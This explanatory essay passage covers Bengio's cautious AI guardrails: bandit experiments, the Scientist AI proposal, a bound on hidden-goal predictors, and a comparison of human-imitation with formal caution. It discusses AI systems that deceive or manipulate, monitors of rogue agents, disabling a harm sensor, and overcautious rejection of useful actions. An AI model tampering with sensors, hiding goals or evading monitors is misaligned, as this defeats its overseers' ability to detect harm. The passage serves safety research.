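Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game played on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Individual payouts vary around this average. A payout above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the round, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. A round lasts at most 25 choices, and the results are averages over 10,000 rounds.

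With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but very little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

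There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail is probably too strict to be useful at that setting. Higher settings still overestimated harm more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a high α usually led to an underestimate.

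The researchers also tested a guardrail that used the true chance of harm. With a limit of 10% per action, it still allowed many explosions, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### Explaining people without imitating them

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger system called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It is "non-agentic", meaning it has no goals to pursue in the world. Its proposed uses include helping scientists and checking the actions of AI agents.

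The 2025 paper's advice is almost the opposite of Mineault and colleagues'. It attributes part of the danger of AI to developers' long habit of modeling AI on human cognition, because people combine intelligence with agency and sometimes deceive others for their own benefit. A machine with only ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws could be very dangerous if it could run many copies of itself and share information quickly. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, adds that a perfect replica of a real scientist would have that person's biases and allegiances, as well as agency that nobody could control.

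Scientist AI still has to learn from human writing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most text into records of who claimed what, and having the system estimate separately whether each claim is true. Suppose 1,000 websites copy one mistaken claim that a mushroom is edible. A system that imitates people would learn to say that the mushroom is edible. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the websites make the claim, and one possible explanation would be copying.

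Training would reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people use its answers, so the predictor would have no direct incentive to please or manipulate anyone. A separate guardrail would compare the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and withhold the answer if giving it raised the risk too much.

The 2026 paper also proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share is one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the chance is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and the training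 does not reward them.

This theorem concerns hidden goals and does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard. Caution in new situations should guard against failures to recognise hazards, so the system would still need something like the cautious bound.

The full system is not ready for testing. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text into claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

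Such a guardrail could be expensive. Bengio told the Guardian that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that if the trusted system is as capable as the untrusted one and costs about as much to run, there is little reason to use the untrusted one.

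### How the two routes compare

| | Copying people | Building caution in |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prior | Human choices, judgements or text | The designer, who usually favours simple hypotheses |
| Who defines harm | People, mostly through what they avoid | People, through a definition or data about harm, though the pessimistic agent avoids new events without one |
| Computation | Affordable for existing models of human behaviour | Impossible to do exactly in most realistic cases, so the system needs approximations |
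| Over-caution | Whatever people show, including avoidance after one bad experience | Increases with the number of improbable hypotheses the system keeps |
| How to check it | Compare the system with people, then test it in new situations | Check the proof, then test its assumptions and the approximation |

The formal route's advantage in the last row is limited. Mathematicians can verify the theorems, but the theorems don't guarantee the accuracy of the neural network that a working system would use to estimate the probabilities. Bengio considers it relatively harmless if the network gives weight to a false hypothesis, because this mostly makes the system too cautious. Missing a true hypothesis is much worse. Testers can't find this error by sampling hypotheses from the network, because the network almost never generates the missing one.

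Tampering is also hard to detect. When a sensor is used to report harm, "the sensor reports harm" and "harm has occurred" predict the same data as long as the sensor works, so the system cannot learn from that data which one people care about. Bengio and colleagues point out that a cautious guardrail with a low enough α keeps both interpretations, so it could refuse an action that would disable the sensor if one of them counts tampering as harm.

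### What people may still have to supply

Supporters of human-like AI can reply that a formal rule is only as good as its prior and its definition of harm, and that both may have to come from people. Bengio's suggested prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit needed to describe it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more digits starts about a million times less probable. The number of digits depends on the language used. If the language has a word for "poisonous", the hypothesis that a berry is poisonous is short. Otherwise the hypothesis has to spell out some chemistry, and the cautious rule may discard it as implausible.

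Bengio largely accepts the need for human knowledge. He wants the system to be able to describe a human theory briefly by citing it, as a person might cite an encyclopedia entry, so that the theory starts out more probable than an entirely new one. The system should then consider any human theory that fits the data and predicts harm. He also wants the system to work out what counts as harm from all of human culture, perhaps guided by a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

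A cautious rule corrects only some of the errors that come with human priors. Suppose a system, like the learner in the earlier switch example, expects any dangerous switch to start a fire 95% of the time and gives an unfamiliar switch a 1% chance of being dangerous. After three harmless presses, the probability of danger is about one in 800,000, and a guardrail with α = 0.001 discards the hypothesis that the switch is dangerous. If the system had also considered switches that start a fire only one time in ten, and had given these the 1% chance instead, their probability after the same three presses would still be 0.7%. The guardrail would keep this hypothesis and estimate the risk of the next press at 10%.

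When engineers add human theories to a broad collection, a mistaken theory will usually make the system lose some time and pass up a few useful actions. But if they let human assumptions limit which possibilities the system considers, it can miss the same dangers that people miss, however pessimistic its rule for choosing actions.
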